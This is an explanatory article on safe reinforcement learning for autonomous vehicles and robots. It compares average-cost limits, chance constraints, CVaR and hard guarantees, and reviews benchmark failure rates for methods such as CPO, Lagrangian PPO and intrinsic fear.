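# Hard safety guarantees and reduced failure rates in reinforcement learning for autonomous systems

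## What reinforcement learning is and what counts as safe

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. Engineers have used it to build strong players of board games and video games, and they also use it to train controllers for robots, drones and cars. In a car, an error can cause a crash rather than a lost game, and safe reinforcement learning is the field that studies how to prevent such failures. Some of its methods make crashes rarer, during learning or afterwards. Others come with a proof that a certain kind of crash cannot happen as long as certain assumptions about the vehicle and the road hold. Authors use "safe" and "guarantee" for both, so readers have to check which kind of result each paper reports.

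### The learning loop

At every time step the learner receives the state, a description of its situation, and picks an action. The environment (the road, or a simulation of it) then moves to a new state and returns a number, the reward. The policy is the rule, usually a neural network, that maps observations to actions. An episode is one trial from start to end, such as one simulated drive. The learner adjusts the policy to increase the expected total reward. Most authors also discount future rewards by multiplying a reward t steps ahead by γ^t, with γ a little below 1, so that near rewards count more than distant ones.

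Wen, Duan and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Vehicles through Parallel Constrained Policy Optimization*, use a driving task simple enough to show all the parts of reinforcement learning. A simulated car goes round a closed track 3 metres wide at a constant 50 km/h, and the policy controls only the steering. The state consists of d, the distance in metres from the centre line, and β, the error in the car's heading. The action is the angle of the front wheels, up to 45 degrees either way. The reward at each step is −(100/9)d² − β². A car pointing the right way scores 0 in the centre, −1 when it is 30 centimetres off, and −25 at the edge of the lane. The policy has to learn from these scores alone to steer left when the car drifts right.

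The learner sees rewards only for actions it has taken, so it must explore by trying steering angles whose effects it does not yet know, and some of them are bad. One bad experience is rarely enough to teach it to avoid an action, because each trial changes the network only a little. Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022) point out in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* that a plain learner explores more or less at random and repeats undesired actions several times before it reaches a good policy.

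How much this matters depends on where the learning happens. A crash in simulation only wastes computing time. *SB-TRPO* (Wagner, Kanwar and Ong, 2025) assumes that training takes place in simulation or another controlled setting, and addresses only the finished policy. The risk is then that the simulator differs from the real world. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) expresses this "sim-to-real gap" as a known bound on how far the simulator's prediction of the next state can be from the truth, which can be used in a proof. When a real machine explores, every mistake happens in the physical world. *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning* (Murali, Deka and Baumann, 2026) gives the example of a Mars rover that must learn which ground is safe by driving over it. Once deployed, a policy also meets situations that were missing from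 its training. *Trustworthy Reinforcement Learning Against Intrinsic Vulnerabilities* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2022) mentions different cities, weather and seasons.

### Failure as a cost

A failure is an event the designers want never to happen, such as a collision. The usual way to signal a failure to the learner is through a cost, a number separate from the reward that is 1 on the step where the failure occurs and 0 otherwise. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2026) notes that the expected total cost is then "essentially" the probability of failure. The two are equal only if the episode ends at the first failure, so that one bad drive isn't counted several times, and if later costs are not discounted. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, a collision at step 100 counts as only 0.37 of a collision. Failure rates measured afterwards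 also need a unit (per episode, per hour or per mile), because an episode may last ten seconds or an hour.

Xu and colleagues justify keeping cost separate from reward by pointing to what they call tempting policies, which earn more reward than the best policy that respects the safety limit. If a problem has no tempting policies, the designer can maximise reward and ignore the safety limit. Driving has many of them. In an example from *State-wise Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2023), a car earns more reward by going fast but is more likely to hit someone.

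### Three questions to ask of a safety claim

A safety claim may cover the learning period, the finished policy, or both. Training produces a series of policies π₁, π₂, … , π_K, one per update. In the terms of Xu and colleagues, safe deployment requires only the last policy to meet the safety limit, while safe exploration requires all of them to meet it. *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* (2026) requires each policy to be safe over an unlimited horizon, so stopping a run just before the unsafe state does not make the policy safe.

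Zhao and colleagues sort the literature by whether methods are designed to be safe during training or only after convergence. Those designed to be safe only after convergence can explore freely, which makes learning efficient. Those designed to be safe during training either need a good deal of prior knowledge about the environment or must expand their exploration slowly from a safe starting policy.

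*How strong is it?* There are four strengths, and the gaps between them are large. The figures in the table are invented.

| Strength | In terms of cost | A driving sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer failures than a baseline | A measured comparison | "The new policy crashed in 3 of 1,000 simulated drives, the old one in 9." |
| A bound on the average | Expected total cost ≤ d | "Averaged over all drives, the car spends at most two seconds per drive too close to the car ahead." |
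| A bound on the probability | Probability of any failure ≤ δ | "The chance of a crash on any one drive is at most 1 in 10,000." |
| Never | Cost = 0 at every step | "If our brakes work and the car ahead brakes no harder than 8 m/s², we never run into it." |

Most work on average cost uses the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), in which the learner maximises reward while keeping expected total cost below a limit. Some authors instead limit the conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average cost over a specified worst fraction of outcomes.

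The strength of a probability bound also depends on the period it covers. *Safe Learning in Robotics* (Brunke, Greeff and colleagues, 2021) defines its probabilistic constraint for each time step. Suppose a policy satisfies this constraint with probability 0.9999 at every step and makes ten decisions a second. A ten-minute drive has 6,000 steps, so if violations at different steps are independent, the chance of a drive with no violations is 0.9999^6000, or about 55%. Applying the same limit to the chance of any violation during the whole drive is far stricter, though papers call both chance constraints.

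Brunke and colleagues write that safety guarantees can come only from the assumptions and structure in the formal statement of the problem. Murali and colleagues state their assumptions unusually clearly: the result of each of the rover's moves is known in advance, the rover starts in a place known to be safe, the safety of the ground changes at no more than a known rate per unit of distance, and the measurement noise is well behaved. The survey by Zhao and colleagues lists assumptions alongside guarantees. These assumptions range from complete knowledge of the system's dynamics, through an accurate digital twin, to a perfectly learned model. Some of them are much more plausible than others for a car in traffic.

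### Three things called a guarantee

Papers on safe reinforcement learning attach the word "guarantee" to three kinds of theorem.

One kind of guarantee concerns the algorithm's convergence. The method of Wagner and colleagues changes the policy in small updates, each of which must achieve a fixed fraction (three quarters, in their experiments) of the largest cost reduction possible within the allowed update size. They prove that an idealised version, run forever on a problem with finitely many states and actions, converges to zero cost whenever a zero-cost policy exists. The practical version works from sampled estimates and stops after 20 million steps. They tested it in Safety Gymnasium, a set of simulated robot problems, where 98 to 100% of episodes were free of violations on the three easier tasks and 66 to 79% on the four harder ones. The harder-task results compared well with those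 of other methods, several of which were safer, but mostly because they failed at the task. Still, roughly a quarter of episodes on the harder tasks had a violation, and Wagner and colleagues advise adding safeguards at deployment.

Another kind of guarantee is a bound that holds with high probability. Murali and colleagues let the rover enter new ground only when its existing measurements indicate that the ground is safe. Suppose the safety score must stay above 0 and can change by at most 0.2 per metre, and the measurements show with high confidence that the score at the rover's position is at least 0.6. Then every spot within 3 metres is safe too. The algorithm also requires a safe path to the new ground and a safe path back. They prove that every step of a run is safe with probability at least 1−δ, where the designer chooses δ. At δ = 0.05, up to one run in twenty may contain a violation.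 Their experiments on artificial grids and real Martian terrain data had no violations.

A high-probability guarantee can also cover a weaker property. Wendl and colleagues write in their abstract that their method "guarantees safety throughout learning", a phrase that would fit Murali's theorem equally well. They prove that, with probability 1−δ, the *expected* total cost stays within a budget in every episode of learning. This guarantee covers all the intermediate policies, but it only bounds an average, so a single episode may exceed the budget unless the budget is zero.

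The last kind is a proof about every step. Krasowski and colleagues reserve the term "provably safe" for methods with such a proof during both training and operation, which excludes work that only checks a finished policy. An action is verified if every state it could lead to is safe and offers another verified action. By induction, a system that starts with a verified action available and takes only verified actions will always have another until the episode ends. In practice, a safety filter often enforces this by replacing any action that would leave the safe set. Krasowski and colleagues tested such methods with five learning algorithms on a pendulum and a quadrotor, and all of them stayed safe.

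The induction depends on the check on each action, and that check needs a model that includes everything relevant the real system might do. Krasowski and colleagues say the approach does not apply without such a model. Learning the safety certificate with a neural network does not remove this limitation. Bouvier (2024) explains in *Safety in Reinforcement Learning* that one would have to evaluate the network at every point of the state space to be sure of it, which is infeasible for continuous states, so the certificate is known to hold only where someone has checked it.

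### Where the surveys draw the line

The most widely used scale comes from Brunke and colleagues and has three levels. Level I is the soft constraint, a limit that training pushes the policy towards but that single episodes may break. Level II is the probabilistic constraint. Level III is the hard constraint, which is satisfied at every step. A hard guarantee is a proof that a stated failure never occurs while stated assumptions hold. Krasowski and colleagues and Bouvier use the same three levels. Level I includes both penalties that come with no bound and limits on expected total cost, which are exact mathematical statements. The four strengths in the table separate these two kinds.

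Other surveys divide the field differently. *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes one earlier survey that separates cumulative limits from instantaneous ones, and another that separates changes to what the learner optimises from the use of outside knowledge or risk measures. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) lists seven ways to write a safety constraint and divides most of them into those that hold on average and those that hold "almost surely", meaning with probability 1. It also marks which algorithms have guarantees during training and which have them after convergence, and gives neither mark to Constrained Policy Optimization, one of the best-known algorithms in the field.

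Surveys classify the same method differently. Dalal and colleagues published a "safety layer" in 2018 that corrects a policy's actions. Krasowski and colleagues place it under probabilistic guarantees, while Wachi and colleagues classify it as almost surely safe both during and after training. A 2019 method by Cheng and colleagues combines learning with a control-theoretic barrier. Wachi and colleagues classify it as almost surely safe throughout, Bouvier as safe with high probability, and Zhao and colleagues as safe only after convergence. Much of this disagreement probably comes from different criteria. Wachi and colleagues classify a method by the constraint it is meant to satisfy, while Krasowski and colleagues consider what it can guarantee when its model comes from data.

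"Hard" is the least consistently used of the labels. Kushwaha and colleagues use it for limits that apply at every time step, but a few pages later they say that CMDPs treat costs as "hard constraints". The later use follows the convention in optimisation, where a hard constraint is one that the optimiser may not trade against reward, even if it limits only an average. Brunke and colleagues would put the same constraint at Level I. *Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning with Viability-Based Action Shielding for Hypersonic Longitudinal Flight* (2026) uses "hard" and "soft" to describe what happens when a constraint is broken, not how strong the guarantee is. Breaking a hard constraint means physical failure of the aircraft, and breaking a soft one means leaving the normal range of speed, altitude or flight angle. *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions*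 (2025) treats soft and hard as the ends of a continuum, and recommends soft methods during training and hard filters when the system runs.

Safety labels can obscure how much failure a method permits, as the driving study by Wen and colleagues shows. They describe their algorithm as "approximately safe", but also as keeping expected risk within "hard constraints" and as able to "guarantee" safety during learning. In the lane-keeping task, leaving the lane counts as 100 units of risk, and the limit on expected risk is 1. The simulated cars stayed in lane throughout learning in all five runs. In a second task, three cars cross an intersection without traffic lights. A collision counts as 50 units and the limit is 5, so a policy that crashes in one crossing out of ten is within the limit, assuming at most one collision per crossing. With discounting, the permitted crash rate would be higher.

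## Limits on average cost and on the worst outcomes

The simplest way to discourage crashes is to penalize them in the reward. The designer chooses a penalty weight λ and trains the policy on r − λc, where r is the original reward and c is the failure cost. Any reinforcement learning algorithm can run on the new reward without changes, but choosing λ is hard.

In *A Risk-Sensitive and Uncertainty-Aware Decision-Making and Control Framework*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained simulated cars to cross an intersection without traffic lights. A car earned 50 points for reaching its destination and lost 50 for a collision, a difference of 100 points. Smaller terms scored progress, smoothness and distance to other cars. Suppose that pulling out into a tight gap earns 2 extra points for progress. A policy that maximises expected reward takes the gap whenever doing so raises the chance of a crash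 by less than 2 percentage points, the level at which the expected loss is 100 × 0.02 = 2 points. This threshold is a by-product of the points for progress, not a limit that anyone chose, and it changes whenever someone adjusts those points.

*Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ray, Achiam and Amodei) points out that no formula converts a desired level of safety into the right penalty weight before training. The usable range of weights can also be narrow. In *Constrained Policy Optimization*, Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017) rewarded a simulated four-legged robot for running in a wide circle and penalised it for leaving a smaller safe zone. With a weight of 1, the robot incurred massive costs in pursuit of reward. With a weight of 5, it kept its costs down but never learned to earn any reward. Rarer accidents require a larger weight relative to everyday rewards,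 and a fixed weight sets no safety standard for the policies tried during training.

### A limit in place of a weight

In a constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) the designer states the acceptable amount of cost and leaves the weight to the algorithm:

maximise J_r(π) = E[Σ γ^t r_t]  subject to  J_c(π) = E[Σ γ^t c_t] ≤ d

Here π is the policy, E is the average over everything random (the starting situation, the traffic and the policy's choices), γ is the discount factor and d is the limit. A problem can have several costs, such as one for collisions and one for speeding, each with its own limit.

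Ray and colleagues give a practical reason for keeping safety rules separate from the reward. A rule against hitting people stays the same whatever job the robot does, whereas a reward that combines the rule with the job has to change with every job. Critics of constrained learning object that someone still has to write the cost function, and that the method doesn't limit any hazard the function leaves out. Ray and colleagues accept that cost functions can be wrong, and suggest learning them from human judgements, as researchers already do with rewards.

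In an invented example of a CMDP, a delivery car can take a fast route, which earns 10 points per trip on average and ends in a crash on 10% of trips, or a slow route, which earns 6 points and never ends in a crash. The limit is 0.03 crashes per trip. The best policy picks the fast route at random on 30% of trips, which gives 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.03 crashes and 7.2 points per trip. Kushwaha and colleagues note that the best policy in a CMDP may have to randomise. The policy in the example also uses the whole crash allowance, because an optimiser will raise the failure rate to the limit d whenever risk earns reward.

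For a small problem with known transition probabilities, linear programming finds the exact solution. The unknowns are how often the policy takes each action in each state. Total reward and total cost are both weighted sums of those frequencies, and further equations make the flow into each state match the flow out of it. Nobody can write down the transition probabilities for a car in traffic, so learning algorithms have to approximate the solution by trial and error.

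### Raising the weight until the limit holds

The Lagrangian method goes back to a penalty weight but adjusts it during training. It combines the objective and the limit into one expression:

L(π, λ) = J_r(π) − λ(J_c(π) − d)

For any fixed λ, the best policy is the one that maximises the penalised reward r − λc. Training therefore alternates between two steps. The algorithm improves the policy on the penalised reward for a while, then measures the policy's cost and updates the weight:

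λ ← max(0, λ + α(J_c(π) − d))

The step size α sets how fast the weight λ changes. λ rises when the cost is above the limit and falls when the cost is below it, but never goes below zero.

In the delivery example, the fast route is worth 10 − 0.1λ and the slow one 6, so the slow route is better once λ passes 40. With α = 100 and λ starting at 0, the car takes the fast route, exceeds the limit by 0.07, and λ rises by 7. After six such rounds, λ is 42. The car then switches to the slow route, its cost drops to zero, λ falls by 3 to 39, and the car switches back. From there λ keeps moving up and down around 40. Over many rounds the car takes the fast route about 30% of the time, which is the right mixture, but in any single round it takes only one route. During the first six rounds, it crashes at more than three times the permitted rate.

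Kushwaha and colleagues describe λ as the price of violating the constraint. In the example, switching routes gives up 4 points and avoids 0.1 crashes, so λ is 40 points per crash.

A neural network changes gradually instead of flipping between two routes, but it overshoots for the same reason. In one of Achiam and colleagues' tests, the four-legged robot stayed roughly within its limit until it learned to run, at around the 350th update. Its cost then rose faster than the weight could adjust. Starting the weight at 1,000 instead of 0 kept a simpler simulated robot within its limit but substantially reduced its reward. Some later versions use a PID controller, borrowed from engineering, which responds to the violation's size, accumulated total and rate of change. Wagner and colleagues credit this variant with reducing the oscillation.

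They also point out a problem with setting d = 0, the natural choice when the cost represents a crash. Cost is never negative, so J_c − d is never negative either, and the weight can never go down. A low starting weight allows unsafe behaviour for a long time, while a high one can leave the policy permanently overcautious.

### Constrained policy optimization

Achiam and colleagues designed constrained policy optimization (CPO) to keep every policy produced during training within the cost limit or close to it. The Lagrangian method carries its weight on cost over from one update to the next, so the weight can lag behind changes in the policy. CPO calculates a new weight at every update.

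CPO first runs the current policy π_k and uses the recorded results to predict how reward and cost would change if the policy shifted slightly. These predictions, called surrogates, have the same value and slope as the true quantities at the current policy (*Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization*, 2026). CPO then limits its search to a trust region around π_k, where the new policy's action probabilities differ from the old ones by at most δ on average, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions. Within that region, it picks the policy with the highest predicted reward among those whose predicted cost is at most d.

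The predictions become less accurate further from π_k, and Achiam and colleagues prove a bound on how much this can matter:

J_c(π_{k+1}) ≤ d + √(2δ) · γ · ε / (1 − γ)²

The quantity ε is the largest change in expected future cost, across all states, that would result if the new policy chose one action in a state and the old policy chose every action after it.

CPO's reputation for safe training comes from this theorem, which is correct but excludes almost no policies when the limit allows only rare crashes. With γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01, the settings that Wagner and colleagues used for CPO, the factor in front of ε is about 1,400. Even if ε is only 0.001, the cost could exceed the limit by 1.4. If the limit is 0.03 crashes per episode, the bound therefore permits a policy that crashes in every episode. Achiam and colleagues also derived an update that provably stays within the limit, but set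 it aside because its steps would be too small to be useful.

CPO's implementation adds more approximations. It treats the cost as linear near π_k and estimates every quantity from samples, then shortens the step if the estimates show a violation. When no policy in the trust region appears to meet the limit, CPO ignores reward and takes a recovery step that only reduces cost. *First Order Constrained Optimization in Policy Space* (2020), which proposes a simpler alternative, warns that such recovery is often difficult and may not work well in practice.

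CPO's recovery steps can also lead a policy to avoid a situation instead of learning to act safely in it. Wagner and colleagues construct a problem with two decisions: whether to go on to a second state, and whether to act safely once there. The best policy goes on and acts safely. If CPO starts with some risk in the second state, its recovery steps never make going on more likely, because going on exposes the learner to the cost. A car trained this way might avoid crashes at junctions by no longer entering them. In Wagner and colleagues' videos of a simulated car that should drive to a goal among hazards, the CPO policy similarly stayed away from the area with the hazards.

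In the original experiments, Achiam and colleagues tested CPO on simulated robots that had to run in circles inside a safe zone or gather apples while avoiding bombs. In the simpler tasks, CPO's cost settled almost exactly at the limit, while the Lagrangian method's cost was often too high or too low. Part of CPO's success came from adding to each step's cost, in most tasks, a learned estimate of the chance of entering an unsafe state soon, so the cost could rise before a failure happened.

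### What a limit on the average permits

If an episode ends at the first failure and later costs are not discounted, a limit of 0.03 allows up to 30 failures in 1,000 episodes.

The limit also doesn't restrict where failures occur. One policy might fail 3% of the time in every situation, while another drives perfectly in 97% of situations and crashes every time in the other 3%, for example when a cyclist comes out from behind a parked van. Both score 0.03, so an algorithm that uses only the average cannot prefer one to the other. But the second policy is much more dangerous for people who often meet the situations where it fails, such as a commuter whose street always has a parked van.

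In a town where such cyclists appear in 20% of situations, the first policy still fails 3% of the time, but the second fails 20% of the time. A limit on expected cost holds only for the mix of situations the designer averaged over.

When cost accumulates during a drive, a limit on the average also allows a policy to concentrate the cost in a few drives. Suppose each second spent too close to the car ahead adds 1 to the cost, and the limit is an average of 2 per drive. A policy may then spend two seconds too close on every drive, or keep a perfect distance on nine drives and tailgate for twenty seconds on the tenth.

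### Limits on probability

A chance constraint limits how often failure happens, regardless of how much cost each failure brings:

P(the episode contains at least one unsafe state) ≤ δ

The chance constraint is hard to solve directly, according to Wachi and colleagues, so most methods replace it with an easier one. A common replacement limits the expected number of unsafe steps. The probability of at least one unsafe step is never greater than this number, so a policy that keeps the expected number below δ also meets the chance constraint.

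Replacing a limit on the probability of failure with the same limit on the expected number of unsafe steps can make the constraint much stricter. For example, a robot that enters a forbidden zone in 1 episode out of 1,000 and takes ten steps to get out has a failure probability of 0.001, but its expected number of unsafe steps per episode is 0.01. The robot would meet a limit of 0.005 on the probability but exceed the same limit on the expected count.

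When the first failure ends the episode, as a serious crash would, the chance constraint is the same as an undiscounted CMDP limit. It allows the same 30 crashes in 1,000, and it allows the driver who hits every cyclist behind a van. The two differ only for costs that can build up within an episode, such as seconds of tailgating. For these costs, a chance constraint can require that at most 1% of drives include more than two seconds of tailgating, which a limit on average cost cannot express.

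### The average of the worst cases

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average total cost of the worst fraction q of episodes, ranked by total cost. With q = 0.05 and 1,000 episodes, CVaR is the average over the worst 50.

It sounds like the right tool for accidents, but it adds less than one might expect when the cost is simply crash or no crash. Let failures cost 1 and happen with probability p, smaller than q. The worst fraction q then contains every failure, and the rest of it consists of episodes with no cost. Its average is

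CVaR = (p × 1 + (q − p) × 0) / q = p/q

With p = 0.03 and q = 0.05, CVaR is 0.6. Requiring CVaR to stay below 0.6 at this q only rescales the requirement that p stay below 0.03. If p is larger than q, every episode in the tail is a failure, so CVaR equals 1 whether the policy fails 6% of the time or half the time.

CVaR becomes useful when failures differ in severity. *CRAX* (2026), a set of test tasks, includes some costs that are either 0 or 1 and others that grow with how far the robot has gone into a hazard or above a permitted height. In an invented example, two policies have each driven 1,000 times. Policy A had 30 scrapes, each with a cost of 1, and Policy B had 3 serious crashes, each with a cost of 10.

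| Measure | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Average cost per drive | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Share of drives with a failure | 3% | 0.3% |
| CVaR, worst 5% of drives | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| CVaR, worst 1% of drives | 1 | 3 |
| CVaR, worst 0.1% of drives | 1 | 10 |

Average cost does not distinguish the two policies, and a chance constraint favours the one with the serious crashes. CVaR identifies policy B as the more dangerous, but only when the tail is narrower than the failure rate. A 5% tail includes all the failures of either policy, so CVaR is again the average divided by q, and the severity of failures has no effect beyond its contribution to that average.

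As q shrinks, CVaR approaches the cost of the worst possible episode, which a designer worried about fatal crashes would like to control. But a smaller q requires more data, because only a fraction q of the episodes counts towards the estimate. Getting 100 episodes in the tail takes 400 episodes at q = 0.25 and 100,000 at q = 0.001. Even 100,000 simulated drives would probably not include a crash that happens once in ten million drives, and the estimated CVaR would then be zero for any q.

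For each possible action, the network used by Li and colleagues predicts a whole distribution of future returns (total discounted rewards), and training favours actions with the best average over the worst quarter of that distribution. If only crashes made returns vary, this would be equivalent to multiplying the crash penalty by four (p/q with q = 0.25). Returns also vary for other reasons, so the method does more than that, but it sets no limit on the probability of a crash. The network represents each distribution by 32 points. If they are evenly spaced, the lowest is near the 1.6th percentile, and a crash that follows an action once in 1,000 times would barely affect the prediction.

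### Keeping every episode within a budget

A designer may want the limit to hold for each episode and not only on average. Wachi and colleagues write this as a constraint with probability one:

P(Σ γ^t c_t ≤ d) = 1

If d is two seconds of driving too close, no drive may contain more than two seconds of it. A limit on the average would allow twenty seconds on one drive if nine others had none.

A policy that receives only the positions and speeds of nearby cars cannot make good use of such a budget, because it has to choose the same following distance whether two seconds remain or none. The remedy is state augmentation, which means adding the remaining budget to the state. Call the remaining budget η. It starts at d, and after each step it becomes

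η_{t+1} = (η_t − c_t) / γ

Without discounting, the update is subtraction, so after 1.5 seconds too close, η falls from 2 to 0.5. With discounting, dividing by γ expresses the remaining budget in the units of the current step. Because costs are never negative, the total stays within the budget if and only if η never drops below zero. The limit on the whole episode's cost can therefore be checked with a single number at each step, and the policy can take more risks early on and drive carefully once the budget runs low.

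The learner still needs an incentive to keep η above zero. Kushwaha and colleagues mention a standard method for constraints that apply at every step, in which any violation moves the system to a permanent failure state with a heavy penalty. If the penalty is infinite and the problem is solved exactly, the best policy never violates the budget, provided such a policy exists.

A trained network meets neither condition. Its penalty is finite, so the expected reward can still outweigh a small enough chance of violation. It estimates future penalties from its training episodes, and an event that never occurred in them adds nothing to the estimate. Many policies also add random noise to their actions. The policies that Wagner and colleagues tested draw each action from a bell curve, which gives a small probability to actions far from the intended one. "With probability one" therefore describes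 the problem the algorithm tries to solve. The failure rate of the policy it produces still has to be measured. Wachi and colleagues list two algorithms of this type, Sauté RL and Simmer RL, as safe after convergence but not during training.

The remaining budget, η, is also least informative in the most safety-critical tasks. If only a crash incurs a cost and the budget is zero, η stays at zero until the crash happens, so it gives the policy no advance warning.

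The different constraints become equivalent at d = 0. Costs cannot be negative, so an average of zero means that every episode costs zero, except for a set of episodes with probability zero. Wagner and colleagues rely on this when they use ordinary CMDP algorithms to pursue a limit of zero violations. They argue that a positive limit is appropriate for things like battery use or wear, but that no amount of catastrophic failure is acceptable in the same sense. The mathematics supports the equivalence, but experiments are needed to determine whether the algorithms can reach zero.

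### The violations that remain

Until 2019, papers used different tasks and scoring, which made their methods hard to compare. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019) offered a common test of 18 simulated environments with separate rewards and costs. Each episode places the objects at random, so a policy cannot memorise a safe path. Ray and colleagues proposed scoring every method on the final policy's reward, whether that policy meets the cost limit, and the average cost over all of training. To their surprise, CPO, which Achiam had helped design, did poorly compared with the Lagrangian methods.

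Researchers now mostly use the successor, Safety-Gymnasium, which still emphasizes averages. *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes it as designed around budgets for expected total cost, with a standard limit of 25 per episode. *SGPC* (2026) uses the same limit on eight tasks and adds tests with stricter limits of 15 and 5. A method can meet all three limits and still commit violations in every episode.

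Wagner and colleagues reported the share of episodes with no violations, which these averages don't show. They trained each method with five random starts and gave the existing methods a limit of zero. In the task shown here, a simple robot must reach a goal among hazards and fragile vases. PPO and TRPO are standard reinforcement learning algorithms, combined here with the Lagrangian method, and SB-TRPO is Wagner and colleagues' own algorithm.

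| Method | Average reward | Average cost | Episodes without violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO-Lagrangian | 2.8 | 42 | 47% |
| SB-TRPO | 2.4 | 18 | 68% |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.11 | 17 | 79% |
| CPO | −1.5 | 9.3 | 86% |

None of the methods came near zero violations, and CPO, the safest of the four, had a negative reward. SB-TRPO's average cost of 18 would pass the standard limit of 25, although about a third of its episodes contained a violation. CPO's average cost of 9.3 came from only 14% of its episodes, or about 66 per unsafe episode.

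In a second experiment, Wagner and colleagues retrained four of the existing methods with a looser limit of 15. On a task where a swimming robot must stay below a set speed, CPO completed 99% of episodes without a violation at a limit of zero, but only 0.1% at a limit of 15. The looser limit allowed a little speeding in every episode, so the drop does not mean that the robot had become worse at following its instructions.

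Wagner and colleagues conclude that on the easier tasks the looser limit made policies less safe without much gain in reward, but their figures include a clear exception. When a simulated car had to circle inside a boundary, loosening the limit from zero raised CPO's reward, counting only violation-free episodes, from 0.96 to 8.3, while the share of such episodes fell from 99% to 54%. The limit of zero had kept CPO from learning to circle properly. A looser limit can therefore help a learner explore, even if nobody wants it in the finished system.

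They attribute the remaining violations partly to sparse costs and noisy estimates, which affect all the methods. A robot that misses a hazard by a centimetre receives the same cost of 0 as one that stays well clear, and the algorithms estimate the effect of each update from a limited number of episodes.

The same pattern appears in simulated driving. Hu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Long and Short-Term Constraints Driven Safe Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, trained policies on 20 random maps in the MetaDrive simulator and tested them on 20 new ones, with other traffic and randomly placed accidents. Each collision or lane departure added 1 to the cost. Plain PPO reached its destination on 71% of drives, with an average cost of 15.25. PPO-Lagrangian cut the cost to 2.56 but arrived on only 63% of drives, and TRPO-Lagrangian cut it to 1.57 but arrived on only 27%. Hu and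 colleagues' own method adds a second constraint, a learned check on whether the next few states will be safe. It had the highest arrival rate, at 91%, and the lowest average cost, but that cost was still 1.31 per drive.

Reaching the destination is therefore a poor measure of safe driving. In a separate test on sharp left turns, plain PPO completed every turn but had an average cost of 3.7, so its cars collided or left their lane several times along the way.

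The intersection study by Li and colleagues counts failures more strictly, since a collision or traffic violation ends the episode. Its baselines include a Lagrangian method and soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard algorithm with no safety constraint. The table gives results for ordinary traffic (about 20 vehicles per kilometre) and for left turns in denser traffic (about 30).

| Method | Violations per 100 crossings, ordinary traffic | Stuck or timed out, ordinary traffic | Violations per 100 crossings, dense left turns |
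|---|---|---|---|
| SAC, no constraint | 21.1 | 3.5 | 35.3 |
| Lagrangian | 12.4 | 13.1 | 23.1 |
| Li and colleagues' best variant | 4.5 | 3.2 | 7.9 |

The Lagrangian limit reduced violations in ordinary traffic by about two fifths, but the car got stuck almost four times as often. The best variant was much safer and didn't have that side effect. The improvement can't be attributed to CVaR alone, because the system also estimates how uncertain its policy is and passes each action through a safety filter that tightens when that uncertainty is high. Even so, about one crossing in 22 ended in a violation.

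Denser traffic nearly doubled the violation rates of both the Lagrangian method and the best variant. The dense left turns were deliberately harder than the mixture of tasks used in training. This shows a weakness of limiting an average. The Lagrangian method had learned to trade reward against cost for one distribution of traffic, and its weight and policy were then applied to another, for which nobody had set or checked a limit.

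## Failures during learning, and why some cannot be avoided

The main measure of safety for a machine that learns in the physical world is its total number of failures, counted from the first trial. Intrinsic fear and conservative safety critics both reduce this number when the only sign of danger is a failure itself, but neither brings it to zero. No method can guarantee zero failures from that signal alone, so a method that offers this guarantee needs another source of knowledge.

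### Intrinsic fear

A learner can return to a mistake long after it has stopped making it. Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2018), in *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear*, studied this problem in the deep Q-network (DQN), a standard algorithm whose network estimates, for each available action, the total reward that will follow. The learner usually takes the action with the highest estimate and occasionally a random one. It stores its experiences in a buffer, draws samples from the buffer, and moves each estimate towards a target:

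y = r + γ max Q(s′, a′)

Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the next state, and the last term is the network's discounted estimate for the best action a′ in that state.

Suppose a car has hit a wall often enough to learn low value estimates for the states near it. The car now avoids the wall, so its new experiences contain no crashes, and the old crashes drop out of the replay buffer as it fills up. Further updates fit the network to the open road. Because all the estimates share the same weights, these updates also change the estimates near the wall, and nothing corrects them until the car hits the wall again. A larger crash penalty doesn't help, because it leaves the buffer with the crash. Keeping every experience only slows the forgetting, because crashes become an ever smaller share of the data. A learner with a separate table entry for every state would not forget, but such a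 table is feasible only for small problems.

The remedy of Lipton and colleagues is a second network, the fear model F, which gives each state a score between 0 and 1. After every catastrophe, the last few states before it go into a danger buffer and the earlier ones into a safe buffer. The number of states that count as dangerous is the fear radius. The fear model trains on batches that come half from each buffer, with 1 as the correct answer for danger and 0 for safety. Catastrophes are rare enough for the danger buffer to keep all of them, so old disasters stay in the training data. The DQN's target then loses an amount that depends on the score of the next state:

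y = r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − λF(s′)

The fear factor λ sets the size of the penalty and rises gradually from zero early in training.

Lipton and colleagues describe the score as a probability of catastrophe, but training on equal numbers of dangerous and safe states makes it a relative measure. If 1% of the states that the learner visits are dangerous, a score of 0.5 means an actual probability of about 1%. The score can still steer the learner away from danger, but it is not an estimate of the crash rate.

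The game Adventure Seeker was designed to expose the forgetting. A player stands on a hill at a position between 0 and 1 and moves 0.01 to the left or right at each step, plus some random noise. The reward at each step equals the position, so moving right increases it, but a player who goes past either end falls off. The simple solution is to move right below a certain point and left above it. The DQN quickly learned to avoid the edge, but with more training it began to always move right. With a fear radius of 5 and a fear factor of 40, all the intrinsic-fear learners stopped falling within 14 runs.

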